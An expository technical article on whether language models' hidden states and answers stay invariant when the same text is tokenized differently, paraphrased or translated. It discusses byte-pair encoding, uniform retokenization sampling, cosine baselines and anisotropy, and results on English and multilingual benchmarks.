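# Invariance tests for tokenizer-independent representations in language models

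## What an invariance test is and what it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are units from a fixed vocabulary, often words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and passes the model each token's index in the vocabulary, so everything the model computes starts from those indices. Yet a model can usually handle a reworded question or a question in another language, which raises the possibility that somewhere inside the model, a text has a representation that depends on what it says and not on which tokens encode it. Researchers can look for such a representation with an invariance test, in which they change the tokens while holding something else fixed (the exact string, the meaning, or a single concept) and check whether the model's internal state stays the same.

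### One string, many tokenizations

Most current language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. To tokenize new text, it splits the text into characters or bytes and repeatedly applies the earliest-learned merge that fits, until none does. This process is deterministic, so the same text always yields the same token sequence (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025), called the canonical tokenization. The canonical tokenization differs between models and is not always what a reader would guess. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

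The same vocabulary usually permits many other cuts. Suppose it contains only c, a, t, s, ca, at, ts, cat and cats. The string "cats" then has seven tokenizations:

- cats
- cat + s
- ca + ts
- ca + t + s
- c + at + s
- c + a + ts
- c + a + t + s

There is an eighth way to cut four letters, "c" + "ats", but "ats" is not in the vocabulary. For longer strings, it is easier to count backwards from the end. "s" has one tokenization, and "ts" has two. "ats" has three, because "a" can be followed by either tokenization of "ts", and "at" can be followed by "s". "cats" has seven: three that start with "c", two that start with "ca", one that starts with "cat", and the single token "cats". If the merge list joins "a" and "t" first, then "c" and "at", then "cat" and "s", the canonical tokenization is the single token "cats". Feeding the model any of the other six is called retokenization.

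Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count the possible tokenizations of a string under real vocabularies. They represent the string as a graph in which every position is a node and every token that fits is an edge, so each path from start to end is one tokenization. Under Llama 2's vocabulary, the word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations, of which Tok + ens is canonical. The paper's abstract has more than 10^267. Almost all models are trained only on canonical sequences, so training never directly rewards them for treating ca + ts as the same word as cats.

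### Layers and hidden states

The model begins by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, per vocabulary item. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

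Attn is attention, which moves information between token positions. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector.

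A hidden state is the original vector from the lookup table plus everything the layers have added since. The token "cats" starts from one row of the table, while the tokens "cat" and "s" start from two others, and the architecture guarantees no relation between those rows. If the hidden states are similar some layers later, the layers made them similar. After the last layer, the model turns its hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary so that it can choose the next one. Since the computation starts and ends with tokens, whether a model computes over tokens or over meanings is a question about the layers in between, and the answer may well differ from layer to layer.

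### Tools for reading a state

The usual way to compare two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths don't affect it. Since the numerator is a sum over coordinates, a few coordinates with very large values can largely determine the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small set of "rogue dimensions" accounts for most of the cosine similarity between states in transformer language models.

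Two versions of a text rarely have the same number of tokens, so researchers often can't compare them position by position and need one vector per text. They can use the state at the last token. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) does this because that position draws on all the earlier ones and is used directly to predict the next token. However, the state there is biased towards whatever comes next. Researchers can instead average over tokens, but this gives each token equal weight, so a word split into four tokens counts four times as much as the same word kept whole. The choice of tokens to average also matters. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) averages only over the user's question, because the instructions and formatting are identical in every prompt and can obscure the question.

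A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a model's hidden states. A linear probe predicts $g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $g$ turns scores into an answer. To test invariance, researchers train the probe on one version of the inputs and test it on the other. If a probe trained on English states also works on French ones, the model stores the property along the same directions for both languages. Probes can also succeed by memorising, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check that trains the same probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low. Even a selective probe shows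 only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix, normally used only on the last hidden state, to an earlier hidden state and lists the tokens that score highest. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20 for the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The readout is rough. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically favours some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. A token that ranks first at layer 10 can also disappear from the list by layer 20. The lens is also awkward for invariance tests because it describes every state in tokens, including any that no longer represent tokens.

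Activation patching is the only tool here that changes the model's hidden states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a destination prompt, replaces a chosen state with the saved one, and observes the output. When Lincroft and colleagues copy the state at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome". What a patch tests depends on how the two prompts differ. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching "The Colosseum is in" from a prompt about the Louvre locates where the model represents the landmark, while patching it from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language, since the landmark is the same in both prompts.

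### The parts of a test

In an invariance test, the researcher changes an input and names the property that the change should preserve. For example, changing "The dog chased the cat" to "The dog ran after the cat" should preserve the meaning. The researcher also chooses where to read the model's state, such as the last token at layer 20, and how to measure the distance between the two states, such as one minus their cosine similarity. This distance is then compared with two others. The baseline is the distance between the states for unrelated inputs. The sensitivity control is the distance between the states for the original input and one in which the property has changed and as little else as possible, such as "The cat chased the dog". A patching test has the same parts but measures the distance between the model's outputs.

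Many published comparisons measure only the distance between representations of equivalent inputs. A representation that is the same vector for every input would pass such a test perfectly, since the distance would be zero after any retokenization, paraphrase or translation, but it would contain no information about the input. Dasgupta and colleagues exclude this case in their definition, which requires the states of two paraphrases to be close and the state of an input with another meaning not to be close to them, "to avoid trivial collapse".

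A representation nearly that useless exists. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. The model's final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects (cats, quantum mechanics, stock markets, pizza) had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A researcher who compared only paraphrases using these states would probably report very high invariance. When the study instead averaged the model's outputs over tokens, the same ten sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.453, so the result depended heavily on where the representations were taken from.

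Transformers show a milder form of this. Their hidden states lie in a narrow cone of directions (anisotropy), so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found an average cosine between random words of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Newer models are no better. Park and colleagues found averages from 0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of unrelated questions across ten current models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for random pairs in three code models, even in the layer of each model where the problem is smallest.

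So a cosine of 0.95 between paraphrases means little until one knows what unrelated sentences score. If they score 0.93, the paraphrases have gained 0.02. Ethayarajh's correction is to subtract the baseline, separately for each layer. Park and colleagues also divide by the room that was left:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu}{1 - \mu}$$

Here $s$ is the raw cosine and $\mu$ is the average cosine for unrelated pairs. With $s = 0.95$ and $\mu = 0.93$, the result is about 0.29. The same $s$ would give about 0.76 with the baseline of Aya-Expanse-8B, the lowest among the ten models, and about −1.4 with that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest. A negative result would mean that the paraphrases were less similar than unrelated pairs are on average. When $\mu$ is close to 1, the division magnifies small differences because the denominator is tiny. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*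 instead subtracts the average state from every state before computing any cosine.

A baseline should include the spread of similarity scores among unrelated pairs as well as their average, because a gain of 0.02 can be reliable if those scores hardly vary but noise if they vary a lot. The unrelated pairs should also resemble the test pairs in incidental ways, such as length. In the code models, a programming language's similarity to English had a rank correlation as high as 0.96 with the average length of the code.

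An invariance test needs a sensitivity control even if it has a good baseline. Comparison with unrelated sentences would catch a constant representation, but not one that recorded only the topic. Such a representation would put "The dog chased the cat" close to its paraphrase and far from a sentence about stock markets, but would not distinguish who chased whom. Detecting that failure requires a near miss, such as "The cat chased the dog." *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a near miss in every item, which has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares the anchor's words but differs in meaning. The model succeeds on the item if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A constant representation never succeeds, because all its distances are equal, and distances drawn at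 random would succeed a third of the time.

### Three kinds of independence

"Tokenizer-independent" can mean at least three things, and they need different tests.

The narrowest kind of tokenizer independence is independence from how a string is split into tokens. It is tested by retokenization, which leaves the string the same byte for byte, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning survived. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, prefer it to paraphrase for this reason, since a paraphrase mixes sensitivity to meaning with sensitivity to wording. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also keeps the string fixed, and compares the canonical tokenization with random alternatives and with one token per character. However, splitting the same text into more tokens creates more positions,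 and so more steps of computation.

Independence from wording within a language is a larger claim. It is tested with paraphrases, and the judgement that two paraphrases have the same meaning can be wrong. Independence from language is a larger claim still. Translation changes the wording as well as the language, so a failed translation test doesn't show which change caused the failure. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. To address this problem, it also reworded the questionnaire within each language by machine-translating it into German and back. The differences between languages persisted, though some changed size or even direction.

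Passing a harder one of the three tests does not guarantee passing the easier ones. A model could represent ordinary English and ordinary French similarly and still fail on c + a + t + s, a sequence that may never have appeared in its training data. Conversely, a model that correctly reassembles every fragmented word may end up with a state that records exactly which word it was, so the state is independent only of how the word was split.

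### An unchanged state and an unchanged part

Part of a hidden state can stay the same even when the state as a whole changes. Suppose a state had only two coordinates, the first for meaning and the second for style, and two paraphrases had the states (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, which would fail an invariance test, yet the meaning coordinate is identical and a probe that reads only that coordinate would give the same result for both. A high cosine similarity can also hide a change in meaning. The states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but if the second coordinate is the one that carries meaning, its sign has flipped.

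Most researchers who argue for invariance of meaning have the part in view. Dasgupta and colleagues split each state into a sum, $z = z_{\mathrm{inv}} + z_{\mathrm{nuis}}$, of an invariant component and a "nuisance" component that absorbs changes of wording. To find the split they record how the state moves under paraphrases and how it moves under edits that alter the meaning, and they look for directions $v$ in which the second movement is large relative to the first:

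$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S^{\mathrm{sc}} v}{v^\top S^{\mathrm{sp}} v}$$

$S^{\mathrm{sc}}$ and $S^{\mathrm{sp}}$ summarise the movements under meaning-changing and meaning-preserving edits, respectively. The definition includes the sensitivity control as its numerator. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) take a similar approach in *Invariant Atoms*. They allow a paraphrase to shift the state and require only that the directions along which meaning varies stay fixed.

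The claim that part of a representation is invariant is easier to satisfy, and somewhat too easy. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and we test twenty paraphrases of one sentence, their twenty displacements span at most twenty dimensions. That leaves at least 4,076 dimensions along which none of the paraphrases moved. Those directions are invariant for these twenty paraphrases but may not be for any others. Dasgupta and colleagues face the same shortage of data and add a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio from exploding, which stabilizes the calculation but doesn't make up for the missing paraphrases. An invariant part therefore has to stay invariant on paraphrases that weren't used to find it, and it has to change when the meaning does.

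## Retokenization: how far hidden states move when the same string is cut differently

Retokenization changes where the token boundaries fall in a prompt but leaves every byte the same, so any movement of the hidden state comes from the boundaries. A model with no invariance would treat a retokenized prompt as corrupted text, while a perfectly invariant model would compute the same thing from every tokenization of the string. Jain and colleagues argue that trained models lie between these extremes, so it is useful to measure how far the states move.

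### Drawing a random tokenization

A long string has too many tokenizations to list, so researchers sample them. They can use the graph with which Geh and colleagues count tokenizations, where each path is one tokenization. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, describe how to draw a path so that all paths are equally likely. First count the ways to finish the string from each position $u$, working backwards from the end as before. If $n(u)$ is the set of positions that one token can reach from $u$, the counts are:

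$$T_{\mathrm{end}} = 1, \qquad T_u = \sum_{v \in n(u)} T_v$$

The sampler builds a tokenization from left to right, choosing each token with probability proportional to the number of ways to tokenize the text that remains after it.

The string "cats" from the earlier example has seven tokenizations. Three of them start with "c", two with "ca", one with "cat" and one with "cats", so the walk picks these first tokens with probabilities 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The sequence c + a + t + s then has probability 3/7 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/7, the same as the single token "cats". A walk that chose evenly among the available tokens at each step would produce the single token with probability 1/4 and c + a + t + s with probability 1/16.

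Uniform sampling is a harsh test. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that uniform sampling would amount to flipping a fair coin at each boundary between letters if the vocabulary contained every possible piece. "Revolution" has nine such boundaries, so it would get 4.5 cuts on average. In one of their uniform samples, "Which choice has the" takes 13 tokens instead of four. Language models assign very little probability to sequences like that. Pohl and colleagues found that much of the probability outside the canonical tokenization belongs to nearly canonical sequences, such as those with one token split in two.

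Researchers who want milder changes have to limit the number of cuts. Jain and colleagues split each canonical token into shorter tokens with probability $p$. They choose uniformly among the token's valid splits, using a recursive algorithm from *Broken Tokens?*. The results are always finer than the canonical tokenization, because no new token can cross an original token boundary. The procedure leaves chat markers and other control tokens unchanged, so it preserves the formatting around the prompt.

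Another method, StochasTok, picks a token at random, replaces it with a pair of vocabulary tokens that spell it, and repeats. Steger and colleagues show that this favours some tokenizations over others. In the "cats" example, two rounds produce ca + t + s with probability 3/8 but c + at + s with probability 1/8, partly because two sequences of splits lead to the first and only one leads to the second. StochasTok also cannot produce some tokenizations. Under the vocabulary in their example, no series of two-way splits turns "revolution" into re + vol + ution, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Their alternatives fix the number of cuts and sample uniformly among the tokenizations with that many.

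An older method, BPE-dropout, skips merges at random while the tokenizer runs, which gives poor control over how much the tokenization changes. Steger and colleagues applied it 50,000 times to one sentence, skipping each merge with probability 0.5, and got between 6 and 44 extra cuts. A study that plots the movement of hidden states against the dropout rate would therefore average over very different perturbations at each point.

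### The last token's state over pretraining

Jain and colleagues studied OLMo-2-7B, an open model with checkpoints (saved copies) available from different stages of pretraining. They took their prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, each with the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. They retokenized the prompts with $p = 0.5$ and recorded each layer's hidden state at the last prompt token.

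Let $h_\ell^{(0)}$ be that state at layer $\ell$ for the canonical tokenization and $h_\ell^{(j)}$ the state for retokenization $j$. The displacement is $x_\ell^{(j)} = h_\ell^{(j)} - h_\ell^{(0)}$. With $S$ retokenizations and $D$ numbers in each state, the paper summarises the displacements as a mean and a variance:

$$m_\ell = \left\| \bar{x}_\ell \right\|, \qquad \bar{x}_\ell = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} x_\ell^{(j)}$$

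$$\mathrm{Var}_\ell = \frac{1}{(D-1)S}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left(x_{\ell,i}^{(j)} - \bar{x}_{\ell,i}\right)^2$$

The mean displacement is large if retokenizations move the state in a consistent direction, and the variance is large if they move it in different directions. For example, if two retokenizations displace a state by (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the mean is (0, 0) and the variance is 9. If both displace it by (3, 0), the mean is (3, 0) and the variance is 0.

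The two quantities are on different scales, because the mean is the length of a whole vector while the variance is roughly an average per coordinate. The average squared displacement is $m_\ell^2 + (D-1)\mathrm{Var}_\ell$. In a state of 4,096 numbers, a variance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical distance of about 6.4. Random scatter alone also keeps the mean above zero, by an amount that depends on the sample size. If 30 retokenizations moved the state in random directions, the average displacement would still be about 18% as long as a typical one.

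Both quantities fell substantially during pretraining, but neither reached zero. The mean displacement levelled off in every layer the researchers plotted except the last, layer 32, where it grew. They conclude that the model learns to represent different tokenizations of a prompt more similarly while still encoding differences between them.

A further experiment shows that the model learns to use retokenized text. The researchers gave it a retokenized passage from Wikipedia, told it that the next passage was identical, and measured how well it predicted the canonical version token by token. Without the retokenized copy, the average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) was about 2.5 nats, or a probability of 8%. With the copy, it was about 0.06 nats, or 94%. Across the pretraining checkpoints, surprisal stopped improving without the copy but kept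 falling with it. This result is good evidence that the model learned something about how tokens combine, and it doesn't depend on measuring distances between hidden states.

The differences that remain affect what the model writes. Jain and colleagues ran the model on $k$ retokenizations of each problem, always taking the most probable next token, and counted the problem as solved if at least one of the $k$ answers was correct. This score, pass@retok, rises with $k$, so different tokenizations lead to different answers. Retokenization solved some HumanEval problems that no other method solved, although random sampling from the canonical prompt solved more overall.

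### Is the decline invariance?

Jain and colleagues do not divide the displacement by the distance between the states of unrelated prompts. Suppose the typical displacement fell from 20 to 10 over pretraining. If the distance between the states of two different programming problems rose from 20 to 100 in the same period, the model has learned to distinguish problems and to largely ignore how their text is cut. If that distance also fell from 20 to 10, all the states have moved closer together, and retokenizing a problem still moves its state as far as switching to another problem would. Calculating this baseline would take little extra computation, since the researchers already had the states for several problems at each checkpoint.

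The same issue affects the growth in the last layer. By their account, layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} h_j^2}}$$

No attention or MLP layer intervenes, so the growth in distance can't come from further processing of the text. Suppose two tokenizations of a string produce states of 4,096 numbers, each of length 32, that are 2 apart. With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm gives every state a length of 64, so these two end up 4 apart. But the states of two unrelated prompts, also of length 32 and 20 apart, would end up 40 apart, so the distance due to retokenization would still be a tenth of the distance between unrelated prompts.

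If the displacement falls at layer 31 while it grows at layer 32, the simplest explanation is that normalization increasingly stretches the states as training proceeds, either because the gains went up or because the states at layer 31 got shorter. If the states got shorter, that probably accounts for some of the decline in displacement at layer 31. Layer 32 is the only layer where normalization holds the length of the states roughly fixed, apart from the gains, and the mean displacement there rose instead of falling.

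Some divergence in the last layer is probably real, though. *TokDrift* (2025) compared the hidden states of code models before and after changes to naming and spacing that alter how the code is tokenized. Cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the states, started near 0 at the input, rose and mostly stabilised in the middle layers, and dropped again at the output. These changes also alter the string, so the comparison with retokenization isn't exact. But one would expect a drop at the end, because the last state has to specify the next token, and that can depend on how the preceding text was cut.

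Jain and colleagues also tested typos. In randomly chosen words of the problem description, they doubled letters or replaced them with neighbours on the keyboard. The displacement from typos followed much the same course as that from retokenization, levelling off in all the plotted layers except the last. So the effect also occurs when the string itself changes. The model may have become better at reading noisy text in general, including retokenized words. Or the state at the last token may have become less sensitive to anything earlier in the prompt, including things that matter.

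A sensitivity control would help separate these explanations. Replacing "even" with "odd" in the description of the digits problem changes which program is correct. If the displacement from such one-word edits stayed large during pretraining while the displacement from retokenization fell, that would be a strong result. Typos can't serve as this control because most leave the intended meaning clear.

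*Broken Tokens?* provides independent evidence that retokenized words look like noisy ones to a model. When asked to repeat a word and correct any typos, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 90.8% of retokenized words, and the instruction-tuned version repeated 92.0%. But when asked which of two words was misspelled, a real misspelling or a correctly spelled but retokenized word, the base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. If OLMo-2 works the same way, it recovers the intended word without detecting that the spelling was already correct. The hidden state might then contain the right word along with a false sign of an error, which would explain some of the remaining displacement.

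Jain and colleagues also do not report whether retokenization split the last token of the prompt. The HumanEval prompt they print ends with the three quotation marks that close the description. If a single token covers these marks and the procedure could split it, then at $p = 0.5$ about half of the retokenized prompts would end in a different token from the canonical prompt. They would then be comparing states that started from different rows of the lookup table, which would inflate the displacement, especially in early layers. The typos could not have had this effect, since they change only letters. Keeping the last few tokens canonical would remove the problem.

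### Training on varied tokenizations

OLMo-2 was not trained to ignore token boundaries. Steger and colleagues asked what happens to the hidden states of a model that is. They took Llama-3.2-1B and fine-tuned copies of it on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. One copy saw only canonical tokenizations, while others saw randomly retokenized questions. The researchers then took the 1,000 most common English words, drew 50 tokenizations of each uniformly, and compared the state at the last token with the canonical one:

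$$d_\ell(v, v^c) = \left\| \frac{h_\ell(v)}{\|h_\ell(v)\|} - \frac{h_\ell(v^c)}{\|h_\ell(v^c)\|} \right\|$$

Here $v$ is a sampled tokenization and $v^c$ the canonical one. Dividing each state by its length fixes the problem of scale, so $d$ always lies between 0 and 2. It equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two states, so it carries the same information and needs the same baseline. The cosines of 0.95 and 0.93 in the earlier example correspond to distances of 0.32 and 0.37. Steger and colleagues compare these distances across training methods but not with the distances between different words.

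Fine-tuning on canonical tokenizations did not reduce the distances compared with the original model. Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations reduced them throughout, and most in the deeper layers. This depth pattern makes sense because early layers receive different tokens regardless of training, and only later layers can have finished combining them. Both copies practiced the same spelling questions, so the reduction came from the variety of tokenizations and not from the practice itself.

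It is less clear how far this generalises. The fine-tuning questions used words drawn from the 1,000 most common English words, so the states that Steger and colleagues measured belong mostly or entirely to words the model had seen in many tokenizations during training. Testing rarer words would show whether the model had learned a general way of ignoring boundaries. The words also appeared on their own, so the last token was usually a fragment of the word. Comparing the state at the "s" of cat + s with the state at "cats" is a harder test than comparing states at the end of a long prompt.

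Accuracy losses followed the same pattern as the distances. Switching to uniformly sampled tokenizations lowered the canonically fine-tuned model's accuracy by 29.8 percentage points, while some of the models trained on varied tokenizations lost almost none. However, a small average displacement is compatible with a few tokenizations that move the hidden state far, and random samples can miss these. When the researchers searched for the tokenization of each question that most favoured a wrong answer, the canonically fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, and even the most robust of the other models fell to 69.6%.

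They also derive an upper bound on how much the output of a one-layer transformer can change when $k$ tokens differ. The bound grows with $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of positions at which the two sequences hold different tokens. This works for replacing one token with another, but splitting a token also shifts every later token by one position, so a single cut near the start can change almost every position. The bound as stated therefore probably does not apply to retokenization.

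Training from scratch on varied tokenizations has a drawback. Steger and colleagues pretrained two versions of a 50-million-parameter model, one on canonically tokenized text and one on text with random splits at a rate of one for every two canonical tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token (lower is better).

| Pretraining text | Canonical test text | One split per ten tokens | One split per two tokens |
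|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.77 | 98.08 | 474.72 |
| Randomly split | 53.06 | 43.89 | 30.28 |

The numbers are best compared within a column, because splitting adds tokens that can be easy to predict, such as the end of a word whose beginning is already known. The canonically trained model does far worse than the other model on split text but considerably better on ordinary text. The other model does worse there partly because it learned to predict split tokens as well as canonical ones, so it has to divide its probability among several tokenizations of the same continuation. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying the tokenization of the question while keeping the answer canonical. Much of ordinary models' sensitivity to token boundaries therefore seems to come from what they were trained on, and a transformer can learn to avoid it.

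### What passing the test establishes

Passing this test with a proper baseline and an uncut last token would mean that a model's states are nearly identical for different tokenizations of a prompt and far apart for different prompts. Its representation would then be independent of segmentation, but it might not represent meaning. A state that only listed the letters of the text would pass perfectly, since all seven tokenizations of "cats" have the same letters, but it would put "cats" close to "cuts" and far from "felines".

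The existing results are mostly compatible with such a state. A model can predict a canonical passage from a retokenized copy by matching spelling, without understanding the passage. The fine-tuning questions used by Steger and colleagues are about letters, so spelling was the most useful thing for the model to extract from the different tokenizations. Writing a correct program from a retokenized HumanEval prompt requires understanding the prompt, but a correct program doesn't show that the state at any particular layer was free of the original token boundaries.

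A failed test also doesn't show that the representation of the text's content changed, because both studies measure the whole hidden state. A few directions that encode token boundaries could account for much of the displacement. Testing whether a representation captures more than spelling requires inputs that are spelled differently but have the same meaning.

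## Whether a model's answers survive retokenization

In a simpler retokenization test, researchers ask a model the same question in two tokenizations and compare its answers instead of its hidden states. They don't have to choose a layer or a distance measure, and they can use any benchmark with an answer key. However, an answer, often a single letter, carries very little information about the computation behind it.

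### English benchmarks

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues ran this test on 20 English benchmarks. They used three instruct models (models trained further to respond to requests), each with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model got every question in its canonical tokenization, in a random finer one, and with one token per character. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

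| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The best model kept more than 90% of its score even when its input was split into single characters, although the models had hardly ever seen retokenized text.

These percentages overstate how much ability the models retain on multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns points. On COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect, OLMo-2 scored 93.8% with canonical tokens and 60.2% with single characters, which counts as 64% retention. But guessing would score 50%, and above that baseline the model kept only 10.2 of its 43.8 points, or 23%. On Winogrande, another two-option test, Qwen-2.5 scored 46.0% even with canonical tokens, so it showed no measurable ability that retokenization could reduce.

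A different segmentation improves accuracy on some tasks. With one token per character, Llama-3.1 got better at counting letters (from 66.5% to 73.5%), composing acronyms (from 49.7% to 57.4%) and matching code to a description of it (from 68.6% to 82.9%). Llama's tokenizer normally groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as commas do, the number became 8, 492, 079 and 913, and accuracy on arithmetic with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

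These gains are useful, but they count as failures in an invariance test. Gains can also hide losses within one benchmark. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in each tokenization, it may have gotten as few as 60 right in both. Jain and colleagues found that changing the tokenization changes which programming problems a model solves, so hidden losses are a real possibility. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how a question's presentation affects the answer, therefore takes two steps that retention figures omit. It separates the rate of changed answers from the net change in accuracy, and it subtracts the changes that appear when the model answers the identical prompt again.

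### Why base models write nonsense

The results above are all for instruct models. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, do far worse when they have to write. Zheng and colleagues gave both kinds of model open-ended requests tokenized one character at a time, and measured the share of words in each reply that were among the 10,000 most common English words. No base model scored above 0.317. One answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear".

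Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction training, in which the model learns from example requests and responses. To find out which part mattered, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. The ordinary procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. The score was 0.07 without the markers that separate the request from the response, and 0.181 when the researchers kept the markers but replaced real requests with the first part of a response. The model apparently has to learn that the request and the response are separate texts.

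This fits the earlier finding that base and instruct models both recognise retokenized words but mistake them for misspelled ones. A base model continues the text in the same style, including the apparent misspellings, while an instruct model has learned to reply fluently to any input. So fine-tuning can make outputs robust to retokenization without much changing how the model represents the question.

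### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test beyond English in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They covered 27 languages and six tasks. Two tasks required short answers (school mathematics and finding an answer in a passage), and four were multiple choice. They sampled uniformly from all valid tokenizations, including those with tokens that cross canonical token boundaries, and averaged the results over five draws. The figures below are relative drops from the canonical score, averaged over tasks.

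| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The Llama model is the same one that lost 12.3% on the English benchmarks. The two studies used different tasks and sampling, so we can't attribute the whole difference to language. But results also varied by language within the second study. On translated science questions (Multi-ARC), Qwen3-8B's accuracy in English stayed near its canonical level however finely the researchers split the text, while its accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell much further.

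Zheng and colleagues concluded that models are less tied to their tokenizers than previously believed. That still holds for English and for strong instruct models, but not for language models in general. Their only test outside English was lenient. Qwen-2.5 lost only 3.6 points on a Chinese knowledge test with one token per character, but Chinese words are so short that this probably changes the tokenization far less than it would in English. The result also depended on the model, even in English, where OLMo-2 lost 26.9% under random tokenization, more than Llama-3.1 lost on average across the 27 languages.

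The studies also disagree about which type of question retokenization hurts more. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their score on short-answer tasks, and suggested that a model writing a longer reply can soon build on its own canonical tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite, but guessing may explain their result. Subtracting the 25% that a guesser would score on four options raises Llama's losses under random tokenization on the four multiple-choice tasks from 20–26% to roughly 30–42%, which is more than it loses on the short-answer tasks (24% and 28%). For Qwen3-8B, the losses on the two types of task overlap after the same correction.

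### What fragmentation predicts

Ghosh and Jyothi's main explanation is fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. Languages share a tokenizer's fixed vocabulary, and the tokenizer splits words into smaller pieces in languages with fewer entries. To test whether fragmentation matters, they fitted a logistic regression on individual Multi-ARC questions. It predicts whether the model answers correctly after retokenization, based on whether it answered correctly before and how fragmented the question's canonical tokenization was.

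The coefficient on fragmentation was −1.11 for English (p = 0.021), so one more token per word cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third. It was −0.97 for Chinese but only about −0.14 for Italian and Basque, which reduces the odds by some 13%. This is decent evidence for English, but the analysis compares questions within a language, while the claim is about differences between languages. The Chinese figure is also hard to interpret because written Chinese does not mark where words end, a problem that *Beyond Fertility* (2025) raises for any count of tokens per word.

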